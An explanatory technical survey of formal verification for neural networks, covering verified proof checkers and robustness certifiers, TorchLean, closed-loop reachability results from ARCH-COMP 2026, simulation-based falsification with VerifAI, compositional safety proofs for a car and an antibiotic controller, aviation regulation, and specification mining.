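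A faulty checker can accept a faulty proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make the same kind of numerical error as the verifier. Komendantskaya describes how Desmartin and colleagues replaced it with a checker written in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved its code correct. However, it doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which restricts it to small networks. Carcara, which checks Picid's proofs, also avoids rounding, but nobody has formally verified it. For now, users have to choose between a checker that has been proved correct and one that handles larger networks.

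Even a perfect checker shows only that the property holds for the network in the file, usually treated as a function on real numbers. It can't detect a faulty exporter, and it doesn't rule out the rounding attacks on deployed programs.

### A robustness certifier proved correct

Verifying a verifier directly is feasible if the verifier is simple enough. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) chose the Lipschitz test and wrote a certifier for it in the programming language Dafny. A Dafny programmer states what each routine must do, and an automatic prover checks whether the code does it.

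The certifier works in two stages. The first runs once per network and calculates, for every pair of classes i and j, a limit Lᵢⱼ on how fast the difference between their scores can change. A layer's matrix M can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some factor ‖M‖, and ReLU never increases a distance. With n layers, the limit is

Lᵢⱼ = ‖M₁‖ × … × ‖Mₙ₋₁‖ × ‖row j of Mₙ − row i of Mₙ‖.

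The second stage runs for every answer the network gives. If class j has the highest score, the certifier checks that its lead over every other class i is greater than ε · Lᵢⱼ, where ε is the permitted Euclidean distance. This takes about 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size.

The stretching factors are the difficult part, because programs can only approximate them. The usual power method multiplies a vector by the matrix repeatedly and measures how much it grows. Take a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, which has a true factor of 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the power method gives 1.581, then 1.955, then 1.997. These estimates approach 2 from below, and an estimate that is even slightly too low can lead to a false certificate. Tobler and colleagues used a newer method, Gram iteration, which gives 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001 for the same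 matrix. Its estimates approach the factor from above, so the certifier can safely stop at any point. They also proved limits on the errors introduced when the program shortens long decimals and approximates square roots.

The main theorem is that if the certifier approves a list of scores, the network gives the same answer for every input within distance ε of any input that produces those scores. The proof covers the actual Dafny code, which calculates with exact fractions. It uses three textbook facts about vectors and matrices as axioms, which Dafny accepts without proof. These facts are true, so the main risk is a mistake in how they were written down. Users also have to trust Dafny and its compiler.

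A certifier that rejected every answer would satisfy the same theorem, so only experiments can show whether this one is useful. The table gives results on test images. "Certified and correct" is the percentage of images for which the network's label is correct and the certifier approves it. The time is for the first stage, on a laptop.

| Data and ε | Hidden units | Accuracy | Certified and correct | Time for the limits |
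|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1,024 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 1,664 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

An unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues scores at most 0.22 points higher on the same networks, so verification sacrifices almost no precision. The CIFAR-10 figure is low mainly because the verified certifier supports only fully connected ReLU layers without biases, and not the convolutions that most image classifiers use. More advanced networks reach 78.1 percent on CIFAR-10 at the same distance, but with unverified certifiers.

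Tobler and colleagues also found three faults in Leino and colleagues' program, each of which could produce false certificates. One was in the power method, where the program added a small constant to the length of a vector to avoid dividing by zero. This made the stretching factor far too low for layers with very small weights. To exploit the fault, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network while doubling those of the next. These changes cancel out, so the network was no more robust than before, but the program still reported that 98.42 percent of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that distance that altered the network's answer for 8,682 of the certified images.

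The program also certified the answer at every distance when all the scores were equal, even though the slightest change could break the tie. An attacker who knew the weights could search for an input that produced such a tie. A third fault was a rounding error that set the limits to zero for a network with tiny weights, so every answer appeared robust.

The tie shows why the code must be proved correct as well as the method. The mathematics behind the test is correct, but a line of code meant to exclude only the winning class also excluded any class tied with it. A paper proof of the method would not have revealed this error, but Dafny would have rejected the line. Research presented at the SPLASH 2025 conference aims to automate proofs that the mathematical rules behind a certifier are sound. That would save experts a great deal of tedious work, though someone would still have to show that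 the program follows the rules.

As the designers acknowledge, their theorem treats the network as a function on real numbers, which is why Murray could later find false certificates for deployed networks.

### Model code inside a proof assistant

Developers can also write the model itself in a proof assistant, then run and prove theorems about the same definition. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017), Selsam, Liang and Dill did this for training code. Their system, Certigrad, is written in Lean and calculates gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. It supports models that include random draws, so a single run can only estimate the gradient. They proved that these estimates are correct on average. They then trained an image model with Certigrad, and it performed comparably to the same model in TensorFlow.

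Gradient code is a good target for proof because its bugs are easy to miss. Suppose a program computes the gradient of x · x at x = 3. Each factor contributes 3, so the correct gradient is 6. A program that omits one of the contributions returns 3. Training with this gradient still moves in the right direction, but half as fast, so the developer may notice only slow progress. In a larger model, the same mistake can distort some gradients and leave others intact.

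In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) extend the approach from training to verification and to many more kinds of model. They worry that people may prove a property of one object and run another, and describe four ways this can happen.

Exporting a model may change it. An exporter that uses tracing records the operations performed in one run, so it can miss parts of the program that depend on the input. The exported file also relies on numbered versions of each operation, which software packages may interpret differently. Rounding can also make the deployed program behave differently from the model in the proof, since most proofs assume real numbers and deployed programs use finite-precision numbers.

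In other cases, the certificate doesn't cover everything the application needs. For instance, some networks in physics are supposed to satisfy a differential equation, so a useful certificate has to bound the network's derivatives as well as its outputs. If a separate program calculates the derivatives, the proof has to cover that program too.

The remaining cause is ordinary programming mistakes that leave the model looking normal. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and processes ten images at a time, so its scores form a ten-by-ten table with a row for each image and a column for each class. The program should add each class's bias to that class's column. If it adds the biases to the rows by mistake, the table still has the right shape and the program reports no error. But every class now gets the same bias for a given image, so the biases no longer affect which class scores highest.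 A robustness certificate for this program could be valid, but it would apply to a different classifier from the one the developer intended.

TorchLean addresses these problems by defining each model once in Lean, as a graph of operations. The programmer writes the model in a style similar to PyTorch, and Lean rejects layers whose shapes don't fit together. Expanding a list of biases to fill a table requires an explicit operation. The same graph can be evaluated with real numbers for proofs, rounded numbers for execution, or intervals for bounds. No export step is needed between the model that runs and the one in the theorem, as long as both stay inside TorchLean.

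The main theorem about training is that backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, returns the exact derivative of any supported graph if the derivative rule for each operation is correct. In particular, backpropagation adds up the contributions of a value used by several later operations, which rules out the mistake with x · x. The theorem is about real numbers. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so George and colleagues need extra conditions there.

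How far the guarantee extends depends on the part of the system:

| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Gradients over real numbers | Proved for supported graphs, given correct rules for each operation |
| Interval bounds | Proved sound for the core operations |
| Lean's detailed model of single-precision arithmetic | Proved to match "calculate exactly, then round" for core operations, except where numbers overflow or become undefined |
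| Bounds from an outside verifier | Accepted only after a Lean program has rechecked them |
| Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers | Trusted or tested, because Lean's logic cannot look inside them |
| GPU kernels | Trusted or tested |

A GPU kernel is a routine that carries out an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. TorchLean specifies what each operation should compute and can call a kernel to compute it quickly, but there is no proof that the kernel's result agrees with the specification. The result can vary because the order of addition may change and the manufacturer's library may switch between versions of a routine. George and colleagues therefore record the agreement as an assumption, which developers can test under stated conditions. This assumption is a large exception to what is proved, because practically all large models run on such kernels.

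TorchLean's verification results are modest so far. On 30 robustness problems with MNIST images, its interval bounds proved none and its linear bounds proved 6. With α-CROWN bounds computed by an outside program, the total was 13, but these count as TorchLean results only once the Lean checker has confirmed the bounds. Even the 6 rely on two steps outside the proof. A Python script converted the networks and specifications into another format, and Lean calculated the bounds with its fast floating-point numbers.

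TorchLean can avoid the fast numbers, but it then runs very slowly. For one step in the design of a small controller, an ordinary Python program took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds with its detailed model of single-precision arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. For now, TorchLean is more useful for defining exactly what a model computes and listing the assumptions behind a claim than for proving properties of large networks. George and colleagues say they don't aim to compete with specialised verifiers.

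### Proofs written by language models

Tobler and colleagues estimate, citing experience with the seL4 kernel, that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Language models could reduce this effort considerably. Proofs are unusually safe to delegate to them because a proof assistant checks every step in the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it. It rejects flawed proofs, so they waste only time.

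People still have to read the theorem and the axioms. A single false axiom makes it possible to prove anything, and a theorem about the wrong definition of robustness would pass every check. In the Dafny certifier, they have to read the definitions of the network and robustness, along with the three axioms, which is far less work than reading the whole proof.

There is little published evidence yet on how much work language models save on proofs about neural-network code. Komendantskaya mentions machine learning as a way to search for proofs and suggest useful lemmas, but gives no measurements. The closest result is for a verifier, vibecheck, which Claude Code wrote. Its high score shows that it rarely fails on competition problems, which is weaker than a proof that it is sound. If vibecheck produced certificates that a small, verified program could check, users could rely on its answers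 without trusting its code or the AI agent that wrote it.

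## Can the whole system be specified instead of the component?

Seshia and colleagues conclude that a learned component may not need a formal specification if people can write an end-to-end specification of the whole system, or at least of some part that contains the component. For example, it is easy to write down that two cars must stay a certain distance apart, even though nobody can write down what it means to recognise a car. Such an end-to-end specification stays the same when developers retrain or replace the network.

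Specifying the whole system makes the proof harder, however. The verifiers described so far check a single pass through a network, from inputs to outputs. The distance between two cars depends on a series of decisions and on how the cars move in between, so a proof also needs a model of the vehicles and of what the other driver might do.

### Braking behind another car

Adaptive cruise control is a standard test problem for such proofs. A network controls the acceleration of a car that follows another on a straight road. It has five layers of 20 units and receives five numbers: the speed to aim for (30 metres per second), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed v, the distance D to the car ahead, and the difference in speed. The specification is:

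for all times t from 0 to 5 seconds: D(t) ≥ 10 + 1.4 · v(t).

At the start, the following car is 10 to 11 metres along the road and travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The lead car is 90 to 110 metres along and travels at 32 to 32.2. The distance between them is therefore at least 90 − 11 = 79 metres, and the required distance is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 metres. Then the lead car brakes with a command of −2 metres per second squared. In the model, a car's acceleration a approaches the commanded value c after a short delay:

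a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where a′ is the rate at which a changes and the last term is air drag.

A rough calculation indicates how demanding the requirement is. In five seconds the lead car slows to about 23 metres per second and covers about 139 metres. A following car that held its speed of 30.2 metres per second would cover 151 metres, so the distance would shrink from 79 to about 67 metres, which is still enough. But if the network kept commanding an acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the distance would fall to about 52 metres while the required distance rose to about 61. The network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so the proof has to show that none of its 50 decisions leads to a violation from any permitted starting state.

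### Pushing a set of states around the loop

Closed-loop reachability handles all the starting states at once. The tool first bounds the commands that the network can give over the set of permitted starting states, using linear bounds or zonotopes. It then solves the equations of motion for the whole set and encloses every state the cars can pass through in the next 0.1 seconds. If the distance is large enough in all of them, the states at the end of that interval become the next starting set. The proof is complete after 50 rounds without a possible violation.

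Each set must contain every state the cars can reach, but it usually contains some unreachable ones too. The next round starts from this set and adds more unreachable states. For example, suppose the state is a single number x between −1 and 1, the network returns u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The true range halves each round. A tool that keeps only the range of u, from −0.5 to 0.5, calculates that x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The calculated range grows by half each round, and after 50 rounds it extends past 600 million in both directions, although the real state is practically zero.

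The remedy is to keep u as a formula in x. If the tool represents u as −x/2 with an error of at most 0.01, the next state is x/2 with the same error, and the accumulated excess is never more than 0.02. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN, does this by combining linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the motion, which are polynomials plus an interval for the error. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges. But networks and physical systems are nonlinear, so these formulas are approximations, and they usually get worse as the set grows. A slightly oversized set can therefore lead to a much larger one a few rounds later. Splitting the starting set into small pieces helps, but the calculation must then be repeated for each piece.

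### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify physical systems under computer control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for systems with neural controllers. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) competed on 12 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s | Holds (all four tools) |
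| TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight | Stay within bounds for 20 s, or reach a target within 5 s | Holds for all three controllers |
| Unicycle, a simple car | Reach a target within 10 s | Holds |
| Attitude control of a rotating body | Avoid an unsafe region for 3 s | Holds |
| Quadrotor | Reach an altitude and stay there, within 5 s | Holds (two tools) |
| Navigation | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal at 6 s | Holds for both controllers |
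| Single pendulum | Keep the angle within bounds from 0.5 to 1 s | Holds (three tools), but immrax found a violation |
| Double pendulum | Stay within bounds for up to 1 s | Holds for one controller, fails for the other |
| VerticalCAS, aircraft collision avoidance | Stay at least 100 feet above or below another aircraft | Holds in 3 of 8 cases, fails in 5 |
| Airplane | Keep position and angles within bounds for 2 s | Fails |
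| CartPole | Balance a pole from 8 to 10 s | Holds on a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | Undecided |

(For attitude control, the report's results table marks immrax's answer as a violation, while the text says that immrax verified the benchmark.)

The cruise-control proofs took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. The networks are small, with at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and none processes camera images. The outcomes are essentially the same as in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which compared five tools on the same benchmarks. JuliaReach has become considerably faster since then, but it has not resolved the open cases.

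CartPole is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 rounds. CORA completed the proof only after reducing each of the four starting ranges to 40 percent of its width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original starting set.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the trouble with docking to its speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of position. The margin is also very thin. In the worst corner of the starting set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a small overestimate in the calculated set looks like a violation. CORA's sets grew uncontrollably, although its simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach could prove the property when the starting speeds were halved.

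Training affects these proofs as much as it affects robustness proofs. One of the two navigation controllers was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher reward, and CORA took 412 seconds to verify it. The other was trained using sets of states instead of single states, and CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds.

### Searching for violations with a numerical score

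No tool in the competition could handle a car that steers by camera. For such systems, engineers can still run simulations and check each run against the end-to-end specification. Random simulation is wasteful, though, because most runs are uneventful and a pass/fail result doesn't show which ones came close to an accident.

Signal temporal logic addresses this by giving each run a number. It is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities such as f(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the state at time t. Users combine these with "not", "and", "or" and operators for time intervals. Every formula has a score at each time t:

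| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not A | Minus the score of A |
| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | The larger of the two scores |
| always A, from a to b seconds ahead | The lowest score of A between t + a and t + b |
| eventually A, from a to b seconds ahead | The highest score of A between t + a and t + b |

The full logic also has an "until" operator. A run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. The cruise-control requirement is "always D − 10 − 1.4v ≥ 0, from 0 to 5 seconds ahead", so its score is the smallest value of D − 10 − 1.4v during the run. The car that holds its speed scores about 15, and the one that keeps accelerating scores about −9. A search algorithm can change the starting conditions slightly, check whether the score drops, and continue in that direction if it does.

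*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that works this way. It uses metric temporal logic, a closely related logic that can also give a numerical score. VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, so it needs no equations for the network or the vehicle. It searches over meaningful features of the scene, such as the positions and colours of cars, rather than over pixels. The user lists these features or describes a whole family of scenes in a language called Scenic, and the simulator turns each choice into camera images.

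In one experiment, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones from camera images, and a conventional controller began a lane change when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The specification required the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot during the lane change. VerifAI could vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. The simulations showed that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

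Nobody had to specify what a traffic cone looks like to find this fault, which is the advantage Seshia and colleagues hoped for. But a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none. Dreossi and colleagues also tested a network that balances a pole on a cart, varying the starting position and the pole's mass and length, and 38 of 1,000 runs failed. Even if all 1,000 had succeeded, they could have been used to estimate the failure rate only if they were independent random draws. Runs in a guided search aren't independent, because the search chooses each one based on earlier runs.

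### Joining a network proof to a system proof

Reachability tools usually cover a fixed period, such as five seconds. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, want guarantees with no time limit, so they divide the proof into two parts. Let Φ be the end-to-end specification, N the network, S the surrounding software and W the physical world. They look for a property ψ of the network alone such that:

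ψ(N) holds, and for every function f: if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f))).

A network verifier proves the first part. The second part covers every function with the property ψ, so people prove it in a proof assistant without looking inside the network.

One of their examples is the simulated car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. The end-to-end specification says that the car never leaves the road. For ψ they use the requirement that Vehicle's designers had already written for this network, with x as the current position reading and y as the previous one:

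if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The system proof is short enough to follow by hand. Suppose the car was at p one step ago and is now at q. Its velocity and the wind together moved it by q − p. In the next step, the network changes the velocity by N(x, y) and the wind changes by some amount δ, so the next position is

q + (q − p) + N(x, y) + δ.

ψ implies that N(x, y) = −2x + y + r, where |r| < 1.25. The readings are x = q + e and y = p + d, where |e| and |d| are at most 0.25. Substituting these cancels both positions and leaves δ + r + d − 2e, whose absolute value is less than 1 + 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3. The car is therefore within 3 metres of the centre after the next step, and its sensor reading is within 3.25. That is the input condition of ψ, so the same argument applies to every later step, and the car never leaves a road that extends 3 metres to either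 side.

Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in four proof assistants: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. None of them rechecks the first part. Vehicle passes the result from Marabou, the network verifier, to the proof assistant as an axiom or assumption, so users have to trust both tools. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can confirm that the network file hasn't changed since Marabou checked it.

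### The drug-dosing proof

The antibiotic controller Vancomycert is a more ambitious example, because drug concentration changes continuously. Sirman and colleagues model the body as a single volume V. At time t after a dose D, the concentration due to that dose is

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it. The concentration rises, peaks at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and then falls. The peak is proportional to the dose, and k denotes the peak per unit of dose. For the sample values kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5, k is about 0.32/V.

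The network property, as before, is c + k · f(c) ≤ C, where c is the current concentration, f(c) is the dose and C is the safe limit. If C is 20, c is 15 and k is 0.01, the dose can be at most 500 units.

The system proof adds up the contributions of all doses and proceeds one dose at a time. It assumes that doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next. When the network chooses a new dose, the contributions of all earlier doses are already falling, so their sum will never again exceed c. The new dose adds at most k · f(c), so by the network property the total stays at or below C until the next dose. The same argument then applies to that dose, so the bound holds for any number of doses.

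The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and was trained on simulated patients. Marabou checked the property for every patient aged 18 to 89 who weighs 50 to 100 kilograms and whose temperature and white blood cell count lie within set ranges. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines and covers all positive values of kₐ, kₑ and V with kₐ ≠ kₑ. Marabou needs specific numbers, however, so the network check must be repeated for each patient's values. The exponentials in k are generally irrational and Vehicle can't express them, so users supply decimal bounds just above and below each one, and Rocq proves that the bounds are correct.

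The published theorem is weaker than its description. It adds up only the doses that the controller gives. The drug already in the patient's blood at the start affects the choice of the first dose but isn't included in the total, so the theorem doesn't rule out an overdose in a patient who arrives with a high concentration. This looks repairable, since the initial drug also only declines and the same argument would cover it.

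Marabou can't handle certain inequalities, so Sirman and colleagues require the network's output to be strictly positive and, above 99 percent of the safe limit, smaller than a tiny number ε. The proof counts any dose below ε as zero, so a real device would also have to withhold such doses.

The specification also rules out only overdoses. A controller that never gave any antibiotic would satisfy it, even though the patient might die of the infection. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they wanted to demonstrate the method.

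Both proofs depend on finding a suitable ψ. This is feasible when the network receives a position or a drug concentration. For a car that steers by camera, ψ would have to be a condition such as "the estimated distance is within one metre of the true distance", and nobody can write down the true distance as a function of the pixels. The proof therefore still needs the missing specification of the component, unless people replace the camera and the perception network with something simpler.

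### Assumptions about the environment

An end-to-end proof applies to the real system only if its model of the world is accurate. The cruise-control proof assumes that the lead car brakes with a command of −2. If the lead car braked at −8 instead, it would stop within five seconds, and a following car that held its speed would end up less than 10 metres behind it. The network might brake hard enough to prevent this, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

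Less obvious assumptions can also change the result. The other tools model a controller that reads its sensors at fixed intervals and holds each command until the next reading. Immrax models a network that responds continuously, which is why it found a violation for the single pendulum where three tools had proved the property.

The dosing model has similar problems. It describes a drug that patients swallow, but hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof also treats kₑ as constant. The kidneys eliminate vancomycin, and the drug can damage them, so kₑ may fall during treatment. The same dose would then produce a higher peak than the proof allows for.

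Seshia and colleagues propose that developers work backwards from the system's specification to identify assumptions that are sufficient for it to hold and that the system can check efficiently while it runs. Ideally, these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, so that the guarantee covers as many situations as possible, but developers may have to accept stronger ones that are easier to monitor or to explain to a human operator. The assumptions for the cruise control would include a limit on how hard the lead car brakes. Those for the antibiotic would include a range for kₑ, which hospital staff could check by testing kidney function.

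This reply is sensible but incomplete. By the time the car detects the lead car braking at −8, the guarantee has already lapsed, so the car also needs a fallback that still works at that point. Some assumptions also can't be monitored with the equipment they concern. The car in the crosswind can't use its only position sensor to confirm that this sensor is accurate to 0.25 metres, and a camera that misses a vehicle can't be used to detect the miss. A second, independent sensor would help, but the proof would then depend on the assumption that the two don't fail together. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues said that they had extracted monitorable assumptions in simple cases, but that making this practical would need more research.

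### Finding the part at fault

A crash in a full simulation could be due to the detector, the controller, the brakes or chance, whereas a counterexample to a single network's specification always means that the network or the specification is wrong. Seshia and colleagues suggest adapting the methods engineers already use to locate faults in conventional systems, including counterfactual reasoning, in which one part of a failed run is changed to see whether the failure disappears.

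The crash with the orange vehicle is a good candidate for a counterfactual test. The simulator knows the true distance to the cones, so an engineer could pass that distance to the controller instead of the network's estimate and repeat the run. If the car then avoided the crash, the network's error would have been necessary for the crash. However, an earlier emergency stop triggered by a second sensor might also have prevented it. Counterfactual tests can identify several changes that would each have been enough to prevent a crash, and people then have to decide which part of the system should have handled the situation.

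VerifAI offers a simpler aid, a table of counterexamples with one row per failure and one column per feature of the scene, which it searches for patterns. If most of the vehicles in the table are orange, the engineer knows to investigate color, although the pattern is only a correlation. VerifAI can also use the table to generate more training images.

Sometimes a system violates its requirement even though no component is at fault. VerticalCAS is a set of nine networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, one for each previous advisory. In the competition version, the pilot is descending towards another aircraft 129 to 133 feet below. The tools reported violations for several descent rates, including 28.5 feet per second. But the benchmark's equations show that no advisory could satisfy the requirement at that rate. Even if the pilot immediately pulled up with the strongest acceleration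 the benchmark allows, a third of gravity, the two aircraft would be less than 98 feet apart vertically after two seconds.

They would not be close to colliding, either, because a near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be close both vertically and horizontally, and at that moment they are still more than 20 seconds from meeting horizontally. The benchmark's requirement checks only the vertical distance. End-to-end specifications are easier to write than component specifications, but people can still get them wrong and may then blame a network for a failure it couldn't have prevented.

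### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has long certified systems against end-to-end safety requirements. Its software standards also call for developers to trace each requirement to lines of code, which is impossible for the weights of a trained network. European regulators are still drafting replacement rules.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data. It applies to Level 1 automation, where AI assists a person, and Level 2, where people and AI work together. EASA plans a second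 proposal in 2026 to apply this framework to the rules for each branch of aviation.

At both levels a person remains part of the system, so an end-to-end proof needs a model of that person. In VerticalCAS, for example, the requirement should hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose. But the competition allowed tools to simplify this, and the reported proofs cover only pilots who always choose the middle acceleration or always choose the worst one.

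EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* says that the rulemaking will build on Issue 02 of the agency's Concept Paper, an earlier guidance document. EASA has since proposed an Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, the method used to train the docking and navigation controllers. It also adds Level 3, "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as proposed.

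Manufacturers are also waiting for a technical standard on developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a target of 31 December 2026.

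## How are specifications learned from recorded behaviour?

Engineers who test or retrain a learned component need some idea of what to expect from it, even when they have an end-to-end specification for the whole system. Seshia and colleagues suggest specification mining, which only has to produce a "likely specification". Software engineers had developed it about fifteen years earlier for ordinary programs, which also rarely have formal specifications.

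### Origins in software

Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, set out to recover protocols from runs of programs that already follow them. Their example is a program that serves other computers over a network using an object called a socket. The protocol requires the program to create the socket, prepare it with two further calls, accept each connection, read and write data, and finally close everything it opened. They assumed that common behaviour is often correct, because a working program has presumably passed some tests, so most of its runs should be correct even if its code has a bug. The example program fails to close its main socket under a rare condition. Its ordinary runs still reveal the protocol, and a verifier that checks every path through the code against that protocol can then find the bug.

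The miner first records a trace, a list of all the calls in a run with their arguments and results. It picks out small groups of calls that share data, such as all the calls on one socket, and gives the objects standard names so that socket 7 in one run and socket 10 in another look alike. A learning algorithm then builds an automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows, where each arrow stands for a call and has a probability. Finally, the miner deletes the arrows that a run is unlikely to use, and a person inspects the rest.

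Ammons and colleagues tried this on programs for X11, a windowing system. According to its manual, a program that claims the "selection" (used for copying and pasting) must pass along the time of the event that triggered the claim. Mining all the programs together failed to find this rule because several of them broke it. The researchers then started with one program and added 15 others one at a time. Whenever a trace didn't fit the current automaton, an expert decided whether the automaton was too narrow or the program had broken the rule. Four programs fitted immediately, six showed that the automaton was too narrow, and five broke the rule. Two of those five had bugs, and the other three used the selection for their own communication, a use the manual didn't cover. The final automaton had six states and closely matched the manual.

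*Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that looks instead for invariants, which are properties that hold whenever a program reaches a certain point. Daikon records the values of variables during test runs and reports properties that held every time. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) lists forms such as x = a, x ≠ 0 and a ≤ x ≤ b. If the tests call a routine with x equal to 3, 8 and 5, Daikon might report that x lies between 3 and 8. This is true of the three calls, but the next call could have x = 9.

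For ordinary code, a static checker can test inferred specifications by analysing the code without running it. In *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, Nimmer and Ernst (2002) measured how much the inferred specifications had to change before a checker could verify them. They were surprised that small test suites captured nearly everything needed for verification.

### Testing with a likely specification

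Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and a specification miner finds in its logs that the estimate never changes by more than 2 metres between frames. An engineer can immediately use this rule to test the network by running simulations and inspecting every violation. Some violations will be errors in the network, while others will show that the rule is too strict, for instance when a lorry cuts in and the true distance suddenly drops. A wrong rule wastes some of the engineer's time, but it doesn't invalidate any other test.

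In a safety proof, it isn't enough that a mined property held in every recorded run. The proofs about the simulated car and the antibiotic controller each had two parts: the network has some property ψ, and any function with ψ keeps the whole system safe. A mined ψ is acceptable there if a verifier proves the first part and people prove the second. The recorded runs alone may miss a rare exception. If the estimate jumps by 5 metres once in ten thousand frames, a proof that assumes jumps of at most 2 metres doesn't cover that frame.

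A component can provably satisfy a mined specification and still be unsafe. For example, a network that always returns "50 metres" satisfies the rule about jumps because its estimate never changes.

### Fitting a template

Mining a specification is easier if a person supplies the form of the rule and leaves only the numbers open. For example, suppose the template is "the distance is always at least c" and the minimum distances in three recorded runs are 12.1, 9.8 and 14.0 metres. All three runs satisfy the rule for any c up to 9.8 metres. The miner chooses the largest such value, 9.8, because a smaller one would give the engineer less information.

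The miner then searches for a run that breaks the rule. It can use the numerical score from signal temporal logic, which here is the run's minimum distance minus 9.8 metres. Suppose the search finds a run with a minimum distance of 9.2 metres, which gives a score of −0.6. This refutes the rule, so the miner adds the run to its collection, lowers c to 9.2 and searches again. It stops when a search finds no violation. The final rule is the tightest one of its form that fits every run so far, but a longer search might still refute it.

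Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) developed this method for car controllers in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*. The requirements they had seen in industry included "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle", and older code often had none. Their method needs a simulator and a template but not the controller's equations, so it could also be used when the controller is a network.

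Fitting is fast if the template is monotonic, meaning that changing a number in one direction can only make the rule easier to satisfy. A binary search then finds the tightest value. With two numbers to fit, there may be no single tightest rule. For an accelerating car, either lowering v or raising t tightens the rule "the speed stays below v for the first t seconds", so the user has to say which matters more.

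On a model of an automatic transmission, Jin and colleagues first checked whether the car always stayed below 120 miles per hour and 4,500 engine revolutions per minute. It didn't, and mining gave the actual limits as 155.5 and 4,857. They also asked how long the transmission always stays in second gear after shifting into it, since rapid shifting makes for a jerky ride. The answer depended on how many starting points they gave the search in each round:

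| Starting points | Simulations in total | Mined minimum time in second gear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.1367 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.0586 s |

The first two results were false, but only further searching revealed this. Gears are hard for this method because they change in whole steps. A small change to the inputs usually leaves the score unchanged, so the search has no direction to follow.

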